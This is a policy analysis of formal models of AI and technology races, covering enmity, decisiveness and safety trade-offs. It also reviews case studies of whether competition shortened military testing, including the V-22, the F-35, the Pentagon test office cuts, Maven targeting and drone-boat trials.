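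A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and one trails the other by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win and expect a payoff of s(1 − e). The follower can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. Overtaking is better when:

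**s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e**

The leader can therefore afford safety of at most Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. If it were any more careful, the follower would overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team. With a gap of 0.3, it produces these results:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
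| 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

The same team wins in every row, so greater enmity changes only how dangerous the prize is. The follower never builds anything, but its willingness to cut corners limits how careful the leader can be.

A state can have high enmity in this model without hating its rival. It will put e close to 1 if it expects the winner to gain a large and lasting first-mover advantage, and much lower if it expects to catch up within months. A mistaken belief has the same effect as a correct one. If the true value of e is 0.5 but both teams think it is 1, the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 per cent.

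The inequality describes the follower's temptation, so the follower's belief matters most. A leader that expected only a modest gain from being first would still have to hurry to stay ahead of a rival that expected to lose everything. When the leader's officials talk about global dominance, they may raise the rival's estimate of e and so reduce the level of safety their own country can maintain while staying ahead.

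Competitors have less reason to skimp on safety when the first-mover advantage is weak. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes this point about companies. In the two-team example, the pressure to skimp disappears once e falls to 0.3, the size of the gap. Even bitter enemies may have a low e for a single targeting program if the loser can soon field jammers or a similar program of its own.

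### Knowing too much about a rival

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster when capabilities vary at random between zero and some maximum. They compared three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. With a maximum of 1.5, their formulas give:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Every team knows all |
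|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Teams that know only their own capability take more risks when they are weak and fewer when they are strong. If everyone knows everything, the danger arises when the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues called the danger added by knowing more an information hazard, though the second and fourth rows show that full openness can be safer than secrecy when enmity is lower.

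Adding teams usually increases the danger. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer in capability, and each team is less likely to win, so it risks less by cutting its own precautions. The exception is when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. The winner of a large field is then more likely to be a strong team that felt no need to take risks.

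One implausible result is that two teams that are exactly equal (Δ is zero) and know it take no precautions, so disaster is certain even if they hardly care who wins. This happens because the highest score always wins in the model, so the slightest cut in safety breaks a tie.

### Races decided partly by luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this assumption. In their model, the state with the higher score is only more likely to win:

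**Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))**

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. Suppose one of two equal states cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 per cent if m is 10, but only to 55 per cent if m is 2. When m is infinite, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the earlier model.

If two equally capable states know each other's capabilities, the equations imply that each chooses safety of 2/(me), up to the maximum of 1. When e = 1, meaning that the states think losing is as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent if m is 10, 50 per cent if m is 4, and zero if m is 2. Even these states will not take risks that hardly improve their chances of winning.

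Decisiveness increases as it becomes clearer how to build a technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was keeping its results secret and spending heavily to finish quickly. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have made officials hurry anyway.

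In military AI, decisiveness depends on how much fielding a system earlier improves the chance of victory. If the outcomes of wars depend mostly on deception, ammunition and training, as Weisiger's argument suggests, skipping a few months of tests barely improves that chance, and governments have less reason to do it.

Decisiveness, m, also determines whether sharing information about capabilities is dangerous. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, sharing increases the risk when m is above about 6 and reduces it when m is lower. States cut fewer corners on safety when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. At lower m, luck matters more, so close rivals have less reason to cut corners and the first effect outweighs the second.

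In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed him. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Secrecy contributed to the race and led to too many missiles being built, but there is little evidence here about whether either side tested them badly.

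Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner of a race can cause a disaster, but two rival armies may both field AI, and either one's system could set off a war by mistake. The most important result for fielding comes from Emery-Xu and colleagues, who found that the more the loser's precautions matter, the less careful both states become. Each state bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions, while its rival shares the benefit. If neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, each may cut its safety by up to 45 per cent when both sides' precautions count equally instead of only the winner's.

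### When safer technology leads to more risk

A government deciding whether to field a weapon can usually wait and learn more about it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice. Two states gradually learn about a technology that could give one of them a strategic advantage. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk of disaster.

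In one formal model, making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In an example with fairly low enmity between two states, one starts ahead of the other. If the most powerful version has a disaster risk above about 20 per cent each time a state uses it, both states can settle into waiting, and if the follower catches up, they use only a weaker version. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both use the most powerful version they can at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21 per cent to just under 17 per cent would therefore make each use safer but raise the overall chance of disaster, because the states would stop holding back.

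Once the states are already using the strongest version, further safety research only helps. This point comes sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would use the technology anyway. The lesson for testers is that a safer weapon may encourage commanders to use it more often or in more dangerous situations. Large safety improvements still reduce the danger even after states change their behaviour, so this is not a reason for governments to avoid safety research. Where the model allows several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the safest one, so real rivals could do worse.

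*Safety Not Guaranteed* and Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* reach different conclusions about close races. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when two teams know each other's capabilities, a smaller gap between them always means less safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds close races more dangerous when the follower is moderately hostile or much weaker, because such a follower leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But a capable and very hostile follower may gamble while it is behind and become more careful once it has drawn level. This gamble cannot happen in *Racing to the Precipice* because a follower with a lower score has no chance of winning.

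A large American lead might leave time for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but it may also make a capable rival desperate. Whether the lead makes the world safer depends on how much the rival fears losing and whether its inferior system could still win.

### When everyone gains from speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having a technology sooner has no value. If both teams took full precautions, the better one would still win and nobody would lose anything by waiting. Advocates of early fielding would object that troops may need a system now, regardless of what a rival has.

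Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, made speed itself valuable. Their players must complete a number of development rounds to win a large prize, and they collect smaller benefits along the way. Safe players pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe players move v times as fast, but each has a probability r of a setback that wipes out its gains. Some players start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Over time, players adopt whichever behaviour has been more successful, so it spreads through the population.

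If the prize is large and close, two safe players share it, and two unsafe players share it v times as quickly but keep it only with probability 1 − r. Safe development is therefore better for the group when (1 − r)v is less than 1, or:

**r > 1 − 1/v**

An individual player has a stronger temptation to be unsafe. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe player wins half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. If both kinds of opponent are equally likely, playing safe is the better choice only when r > 1 − 1/(3v).

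These thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent when unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. Above a setback risk of 78 per cent, players tend to develop safely without regulation. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they cut corners although all would be better off if nobody did. Regulation to enforce safety helps only in this range. Below 33 per cent, they cut corners and the group gains from it. At a risk of 20 per cent, for example, universal unsafe development is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, compared with 1 for safe development.

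The third case is a problem for critics of racing because it shows that haste is not always a mistake, even when everyone's interests count. But this result depends on treating a setback as the loss of one player's gains, which might describe a failed prototype but not an accidental nuclear war. Han and colleagues say their conclusions for the short race hold when setbacks affect several participants, but even then the loss is limited to what those participants could have gained.

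If the prize is far away, benefits along the way matter more, and safe behaviour usually spreads without intervention. Players may even become too cautious, in which case rewarding some risk-taking would improve the total result. If the prize is close, adding players widens the range of conditions in which they cut corners and leave everyone worse off, while if it is distant, adding players widens the range in which they are too cautious. Beliefs about timing therefore matter. A general who thinks AI will decide a war in two years has a stronger reason to cut tests than one who expects useful systems to improve for decades.

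### Two states with a simple choice

Governments may find it easier to choose between two policies than to set a precise level of safety. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving less priority to risk. The first to get AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

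A country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival when:

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the left side is 1.6. When c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate and each gets 5, though each would have got 6 if both had kept to the normal pace. When c is 2, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. Reducing the first-mover advantage, A − B, from 8 to 4 would lower the left side to 0.8 and end the dilemma when c is 1.

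But if one country expects the other to accelerate, it should accelerate too, no matter how large c is. The model assumes that the danger is the same whether one country or both accelerate, so a country that holds back still bears c and has a lower chance of being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, concluding that players may deploy AGI as if a shared catastrophe were impossible, however severe it would be.

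Abraham and colleagues then extend the race over many periods, in which countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Caution is easier to maintain if AGI seems distant and careful development pays better in the meantime. In the example with c at 1, if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each period, cautious development has to earn only about 0.07 more per period than accelerating. At 50 per cent, it has to earn 0.6 more. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, but the threat deters only a rival that expects to be caught, so agreements need verification.

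*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion because the danger arises differently in its model. Each of two states either races or pauses to maximise safety. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it raced, and no chance if it paused. A state can therefore reduce the danger by pausing even if its rival races, because it may still win, whereas in the RAND model its restraint would achieve nothing.

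They use W for the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1 and plays the same part as enmity. C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely. A third number, σ, measures uncertainty. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following values of C above which pausing is the better choice:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
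|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control seems less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each should do whatever it expects the other to do, so the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, both pause even without trust. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, so states will pause with less fear of catastrophe.

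If one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races. With a gap of 0.2, C = 2 and the other values from the first row, the leader should pause whatever the follower does. The follower should race, because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Like Stafford and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues find that a follower can be more reckless than a leader.

They interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula somebody always wins, and a larger σ only makes the winner more random. σ is the inverse of the decisiveness, m, in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so σ = 0.1 is the same as m = 10. The model therefore shows that luck reduces the incentive to race, but it does not show that doubt about superintelligence has the same effect.

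The term "pause" is also misleading, because when two states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence. The model compares careful with hasty development, so it is less useful for judging a moratorium but more relevant to a government deciding whether to finish its tests.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that this is making a pause more realistic. They cite opinion polls, open letters and the AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. Hegseth's instruction in January 2026 to treat slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment is evidence against this argument. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

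### What changes under other assumptions

In all of these models where researchers directly varied the difference between winning and losing, a larger difference made states less careful or left their behaviour unchanged. This result holds when models add luck, repeated decisions or all-or-nothing choices. Results about openness, close races and safety research depend much more on the details of the model. The agreement about the difference between winning and losing is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the later models borrow heavily from the first one and all of them assume that moving faster reduces safety.

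*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also relies on this assumption in arguing that states should hold back. We can test the assumption in the two-team example by varying how much safety lowers a team's score. If the score is c − ks instead of c − s, the leader can maintain safety of Δ/(ke). With a gap of 0.3 and e at 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 per cent, as halving enmity would. At k = 0.3, the chance falls to zero. Faster testing could therefore protect a state even if its rival remained just as hostile.

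Some precautions may even save time, because engineers can fix a fault more easily before thousands of soldiers depend on the system. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that accidents might cause a public backlash and slow an accelerated programme down. If careful countries were more likely to be first, caution would be the better choice in their model whatever the rival did.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model by Armstrong and colleagues also assumes everyone suffers equally from a disaster. This might fit an uncontrolled superintelligence, but a faulty drone usually does most harm to the army that uses it. Suppose instead that a failure hurts only the winner, and that the loser gets 1 − e whether or not the winner's system fails. The follower then overtakes only if s − Δ is greater than 1 − e. With a gap of 0.3 and e at 0.5, the leader can raise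 safety from 0.6 to 0.8 without being overtaken, which cuts the chance of failure from 40 to 20 per cent. At e = 1 the chance is 70 per cent under either assumption, because a follower that expects to get nothing if it loses the race has nothing to protect.

Most of the models also treat a state as one person with consistent aims. Roussel and colleagues mention elections as a reason leaders may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interests. Suppose the follower's minister expects to leave office before any accident and treats a disaster as half as bad as it is. In the two-team example, this has the same effect as doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1, so the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 per cent. A cautious testing office with the power to stop a programme could have the opposite effect. Treating states as single actors leaves out influences in both directions, and the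 models don't show which is stronger.

The idea of one finish line fits AGI better than ordinary military AI. Armed forces field hundreds of systems and update them repeatedly, so losing one contest is rarely decisive. This lowers e for each system and gives states later chances to reward or punish each other's behaviour. It also means that the loser goes on to field its own systems, so the risk again depends on both sides' precautions, while each side bears the burden only of its own.

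None of these researchers fitted a model to data on weapons programmes. Han and colleagues said they turned to theory because data on the AI race were hard to get. Roussel and colleagues based their 15 per cent risk on surveys that asked AI researchers about advanced AI in general, not about any military project. Lowering that risk to 5 per cent would change the first row of their table from 1.6 and 8.9 to 2.9 and 5.2. The models can therefore show the direction of an effect, such as less safety when the prize grows, but they give no usable estimate of how many months of testing a government will give up.

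## Whether competition has shortened military testing in practice

Finding out how often armed forces trade safety for speed requires studying particular programmes, because formal models cannot show it. For each programme, the questions are whether anyone cut the testing, whether the system was unready when people began to rely on it, and whether a foreign rival was the reason. A rival was the reason if the programme would have done more testing without one. Wartime haste is not in itself evidence of a race, since troops under fire want better equipment even when the enemy has nothing like it.

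### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its two rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. In April 2000 two V-22s full of US marines approached an airfield at Marana, Arizona, too high and too fast, with the wind behind them. According to The Seattle Times' *After deadly Osprey crashes, Marines' dream machine may face its own demise* (2001), the pilots slowed sharply and the aircraft dropped. One rolled over and crashed, killing all 19 marines on board.

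The V-22 had entered a vortex ring state, in which a rotor that descends too fast at low forward speed sinks into its own turbulent air and loses lift. A helicopter in this state will probably hit the ground upright, but the V-22's rotors sit side by side, so one can lose lift before the other and flip the aircraft over.

Testers had planned to investigate the vortex ring state in the V-22. *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter to the defence secretary from the congressional auditor now called the Government Accountability Office, reported that managers had cut one set of flight tests from 103 conditions to 49 to save money and time. Crews flew only 33 of those 49. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* counts all 103 as tests of the vortex ring state, but they covered the aircraft's flying qualities more generally. Even so, the 16 conditions that managers kept but crews never flew were important,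 because they involved a heavy aircraft at 0, 40 and 80 knots, and a V-22 landing with a full load of marines is both heavy and slow.

Whether the missing tests caused the crash is debatable. Lewis reports that investigators blamed pilot error and a descent far faster than the manual's limit of 800 feet per minute. A Marine Corps source told him that no aircraft can fly safely in such conditions. But the Navy's evaluators found that the manual lacked a strong enough warning because rapid descents had not been fully tested, and that the simulator did not reproduce the loss of control. The pilots exceeded the limit without knowing how suddenly they could lose control. Crews later mapped the danger zone in further flights, and the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, called it "well defined and avoidable" in its *V-22 Osprey Program Executive Summary* (2005). Fuller testing could probably have found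 it before the crash.

Managers had also requested 21 waivers so that the V-22 could begin its operational evaluation, in which military crews fly realistic missions. The waivers excused crews from flying in icing conditions and practising air combat manoeuvres. The marines died during this evaluation, before the Pentagon had fielded the V-22 but while it was preparing to decide on full production. The defence secretary postponed that decision after another fatal crash in December.

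No rival was about to field a tiltrotor when the V-22 was being tested, but its programme manager later said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing possible. According to GAO, programme managers more generally had a reason to put off difficult tests and say little about the results, because a failed test could make a programme look bad and expose it to budget cuts.

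### The F-35

In February 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, said that putting the F-35 fighter into production years before its first test flight had been "acquisition malpractice", according to Breaking Defense (2012). The F-35 went through extensive testing, but factories were building aircraft while testers were still finding faults, so the Pentagon had to pay to modify finished jets.

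According to Kendall, as reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, officials had trusted their design tools and simulations so much that they did not expect test flights to uncover serious problems. Time's *The Pentagon's Top Weapons Buyer Wrote This Headline* argued that no threat had justified the rush, since the aircraft the F-35 was meant to replace could have served longer with improvements. That was a journalist's opinion, and American planners certainly had foreign air defences in mind when they ordered the F-35. But the existence of a rival does more to explain why they wanted a new fighter than why they built it before testing it.

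Overconfidence in simulation could affect AI programmes too, because a simulated battlefield contains only the conditions its designers thought of.

Budget deadlines and optimism were enough to undermine the testing of both aircraft. Reduced testing in an AI programme is therefore weak evidence of a race unless other evidence links the two.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to get an independent opinion of new weapons. The armed services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the test plans for programmes on its oversight list and reports on the results.

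In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half and gave it seven days to carry out the order, according to War on the Rocks. His memorandum left the office with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

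A programme that leaves DOT&E's oversight list loses a reviewer who does not answer to the service buying the weapon, though the service's own testers may still test it. On the V-22, a Navy inspection board agreed to let the aircraft enter its operational evaluation with about 40 serious deficiencies still open, provided the Navy had a plan to fix them. DOT&E's November 2000 report was harsher, criticising the aircraft's reliability and the danger of sudden loss of control. GAO relied on that report when it warned against full production.

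Hegseth justified the cut as a way to save money and remove duplicated work. Lyskawa (2026) reported in *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* that the Pentagon lost about 10 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025. General cutbacks can explain some of the test office's loss, but not why it lost about five times the average share. Hegseth may have wanted less outside scrutiny or faster programmes. Only the desire for speed would connect the cut to China, and his later speeches about a race do not prove that this was his motive in May 2025.

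The Responsible AI Division of the Pentagon's AI office began developing clearer test procedures in spring 2026. It then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to in-person work, neither of which was related to a rival's weapons.

Meanwhile, testers' workload grew. On 1 May 2026, after the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of companies authorised to supply frontier models for its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company releases a model every three months, testers will have to examine 32 a year. At 30 days each, they will usually be examining two or three at once. Each model can therefore get less testing even if no tests are cancelled.

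The department also relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide, according to War on the Rocks. A supplier has little reason to choose tests that its own model fails. The article is a commentary whose writers favour rapid adoption and call the removal of many bureaucratic barriers "long overdue", so their criticism of the testing is harder to dismiss as hostility to military AI.

### GAO's survey of ten projects

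GAO published a study of responsible AI at the Pentagon on 14 October 2026. The Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and 29 of the 64 actions in the department's plan were incomplete as of April, according to Military Times. A council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

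The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, so his strategy cannot explain why it lapsed. The division's main job is to write guidance and help others apply it, so its empty posts deprive test programmes of expert help but aren't evidence that any programme ran fewer tests. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO warned that the shortages could slow the fielding of AI because responsible practices make adoption faster.

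The auditors also questioned ten officials about ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Some of these projects were tools for identifying targets or processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports the least reassuring answers. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

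The six answers about risk may be a good sign, since testing is meant to find risks. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because forces cannot learn from using a system unless someone is watching for faults.

Ten projects are too few to represent the other 290. If GAO had picked them at random, three answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7 to 65 per cent. The selection was not random, so even that range may be misleading. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendations on staffing and on a charter for the council, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

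### AI targeting in the Iran campaign

In 2026 the United States used AI in Operation Epic Fury, a large air campaign against Iran. According to IANS's *AI arms race drives Pentagon overhaul*, Stanley told a House subcommittee in May that AI-enabled systems had helped American forces strike "more than 13,000 targets in 38 days". That is about 340 a day. War on the Rocks reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

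These figures show how much forces relied on AI, but not how many targets it found unaided, how many of its suggestions people rejected, or how well anyone had tested Claude and Maven together beforehand. Stanley stressed speed, saying that work that used to take days "now takes seconds".

The most recent public figures on Maven's accuracy are from 2024. In evaluations by the army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures appear to come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report, where they applied to recognising tanks. Bloomberg also reported that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow.

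The figures do not show how accurate the system was in Iran, because recognising a tank in an image is a different task from using a language model to rank targets, and AI changes a lot in two years. They do show that soldiers had tested the image recognition, knew roughly how often it failed, and used it with people checking the results. In 2024 that part of Maven was inaccurate but not immature. There is more uncertainty about what developers have added since.

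War on the Rocks also cites a benchmark on which frontier models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Such wide variation is a reason to test each model on the task it will do. The benchmark is weak evidence of how models would perform in targeting, where they work from intelligence supplied by people and sensors rather than from memory.

Human checking also needs testing. Intelligence officials have set a goal of making 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If 20 analysts shared that work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Testing the software alone cannot establish whether analysts would notice its mistakes at that pace, particularly when the mistakes appear in fluent recommendations with exact coordinates.

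The pressure to strike quickly in Iran came from the war. Iran was not a rival in frontier AI, and the Pentagon had started Maven in 2017 to help analysts who could not keep up with drone video from the war against Islamic State. But officials can justify the same software by both wartime need and competition with China. Stanley also told the subcommittee that China was investing "upwards of $300 billion" in energy and computing for AI.

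### Drone boats off California

Rivalry with China affected the timetable for small drones more directly. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Officials presented it as a response to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

In a Navy exercise off California in May 2025, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running software from the defence company Anduril stopped responding and sat idle, according to a Wall Street Journal report that November. Sailors warned in writing that such failures could cost lives. Reuters had reported in August that in a separate test, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. In another accident, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents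 to a mix of software failures and human error.

Anduril replied that its engineers test often and expect failures, because trials exist to find faults. This is a reasonable defence of a bad trial, because a programme that never fails a test may have set tests that are too easy, and the Navy learned about these faults before it had to depend on the boats in a war.

The defence is less convincing if production starts before the results are in. Reuters reported that BlackSea, one of the boat builders, was already making dozens a month for the Navy. An update may fix a software fault cheaply on every boat, but a fault in the steering or the sensors could leave the Navy with the same kind of bill as the F-35 did.

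Replicator is probably the clearest case of competition with China setting a military deadline. The Pentagon missed that deadline, having received hundreds of systems rather than thousands by August 2025. The trials show that the technology was not ready under a tight schedule, but not that managers skipped tests to meet the deadline.

### Russia, China, Ukraine and Israel

Russia sent the Uran-9, a small uncrewed tank, to Syria and showed it in Moscow's Victory Day parade in May 2018. A researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute told a conference that year how it had performed. Operators could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away among buildings, instead of the several kilometres its makers had promised. They lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Its gun was unreliable, and it could not fire accurately while moving.

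The Uran-9 was not ready for combat, but it relied mostly on remote control, so its failures had more to do with radio links and suspension than with AI. Russia treated Syria as a proving ground for many weapons, and its arms exporters benefited from calling them combat-tested. These are more likely reasons for sending the Uran-9 there before it was ready than a race to field robot tanks. Russian officials said engineers had corrected the faults, and announced in January 2019 that the vehicle was entering service. But the institute expected such machines to need another 10 to 15 years before they could do the ordinary work of a tank in battle.

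Chinese military writers have also published doubts about military AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on the subject for a 2024 study. The writers worried about a lack of good combat data, networks that an enemy could disrupt, and inadequate testing methods. Some doubted that commanders could trust the systems. China last fought a major war in 1979, so its armed forces have little recent combat experience to check simulations against.

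The articles weaken the common American assumption that China doesn't care about testing. But they don't show how thoroughly Chinese forces test, because an expert who complains about inadequate methods may be failing to persuade their own organisation, or may be seeking research funding.

Ukraine has put new drones into service very quickly, but it is fighting for survival and would hurry even if Russia had no AI. It has also been quick to reject drones that perform badly. According to The Wall Street Journal, soldiers from Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets. Supplying a weapon to an ally at war can reveal faults that earlier trials missed, but the soldiers using it are endangered by those faults.

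In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six intelligence officers, that an Israeli army AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved it for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system about 90 per cent accurate. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to check every target independently.

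If the officers were right, the army had tested Lavender and decided that one error in ten was acceptable. A check of several hundred names is enough to estimate an average error rate to within a few percentage points, though it may miss groups for which the system is wrong far more often. More testing would not have settled how much error to tolerate. The urgency came from the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, not from a competing state's AI.

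### Exercises about the belief in a lead

The strategy documents show what leaders ordered, and the programmes show what happened, but neither shows what an official would have done if they had believed something different about being first. RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercises come closer to showing this. Predd and colleagues ran the scenario six times, and as in the rest of RAND's series, participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

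At the start, the players received intelligence that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, an American company claimed that it had already reached AGI and asked for the government's support. The players then debated what to recommend to the president.

Belief in a first-mover advantage made some players readier to bypass normal procedures. It also affected how seriously players considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who feared falling behind more than they feared AI itself wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead in return for an understanding with China.

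Girven, writing for the RAND team, says that 52 two-hour exercises across nine scenarios took more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 players per exercise, so the six runs of Two Moonshots probably involved around 80 people. He says the exercises' purpose is preparedness rather than prediction.

RAND could tell a random half of the groups that the lead would last two years and the rest that it would last a month, to test whether belief in a first-mover advantage causes players' haste or is more common among bold players. The scenario also begins with a Chinese crash programme, so every player is in a race from the start. The players wanted to bypass procedures for making policy, and none of them had to decide whether to cancel a weapons test.

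Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. They reported that races between players were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. They relied on facilitators' observations over four years, which can reveal patterns but cannot separate the players' beliefs from the pressures created by the game's design.

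### Slow adoption under orders to hurry

AI often reaches American forces slowly, which suggests that fear of China has not overwhelmed the Pentagon's caution. The department missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's seven leading projects, according to War on the Rocks. Security approvals are still slow, and new engineers may wait most of a year for a clearance. Pentagon-owned computing facilities take six to eighteen months to accredit, and classified or complex ones can take more than two years.

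Even the success that officials advertise is modest. In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, Rogelberg (2026) reported in June that adoption was still below 50 per cent. A 1,775 per cent rise means use is almost 19 times what it was, which is possible only because there was so little before.

These delays are good evidence that a leader's order to hurry does not automatically get AI fielded, but weak evidence that the testing is thorough. Security approval does not establish whether a model can recognise a tank in snow. A system that waited 18 months for that approval but had only a week of performance trials would still be immature.

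The missed demonstrations are ambiguous for the same reason. Project leaders may have found faults and refused to show systems that were not ready, which would mean that testing worked as intended. They may also have lacked data, computers or staff. The department has not commented publicly on the projects' status.

### Separating rivalry from other pressures

American officials openly say that competition with China is one of their reasons for speed, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive some testing requirements. Competition could therefore shorten testing. But in none of the cases since 2025 can outsiders compare a military AI system's original test plan with the tests completed and trace the difference to fear of a rival.

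Other pressures could also shorten testing. A programme manager may lose money not spent by the end of the financial year. A supplier earns more by delivering early and knows more about its product than the buyer does. A minister who cuts a test office can claim a saving long before anyone knows what the missing tests would have found.

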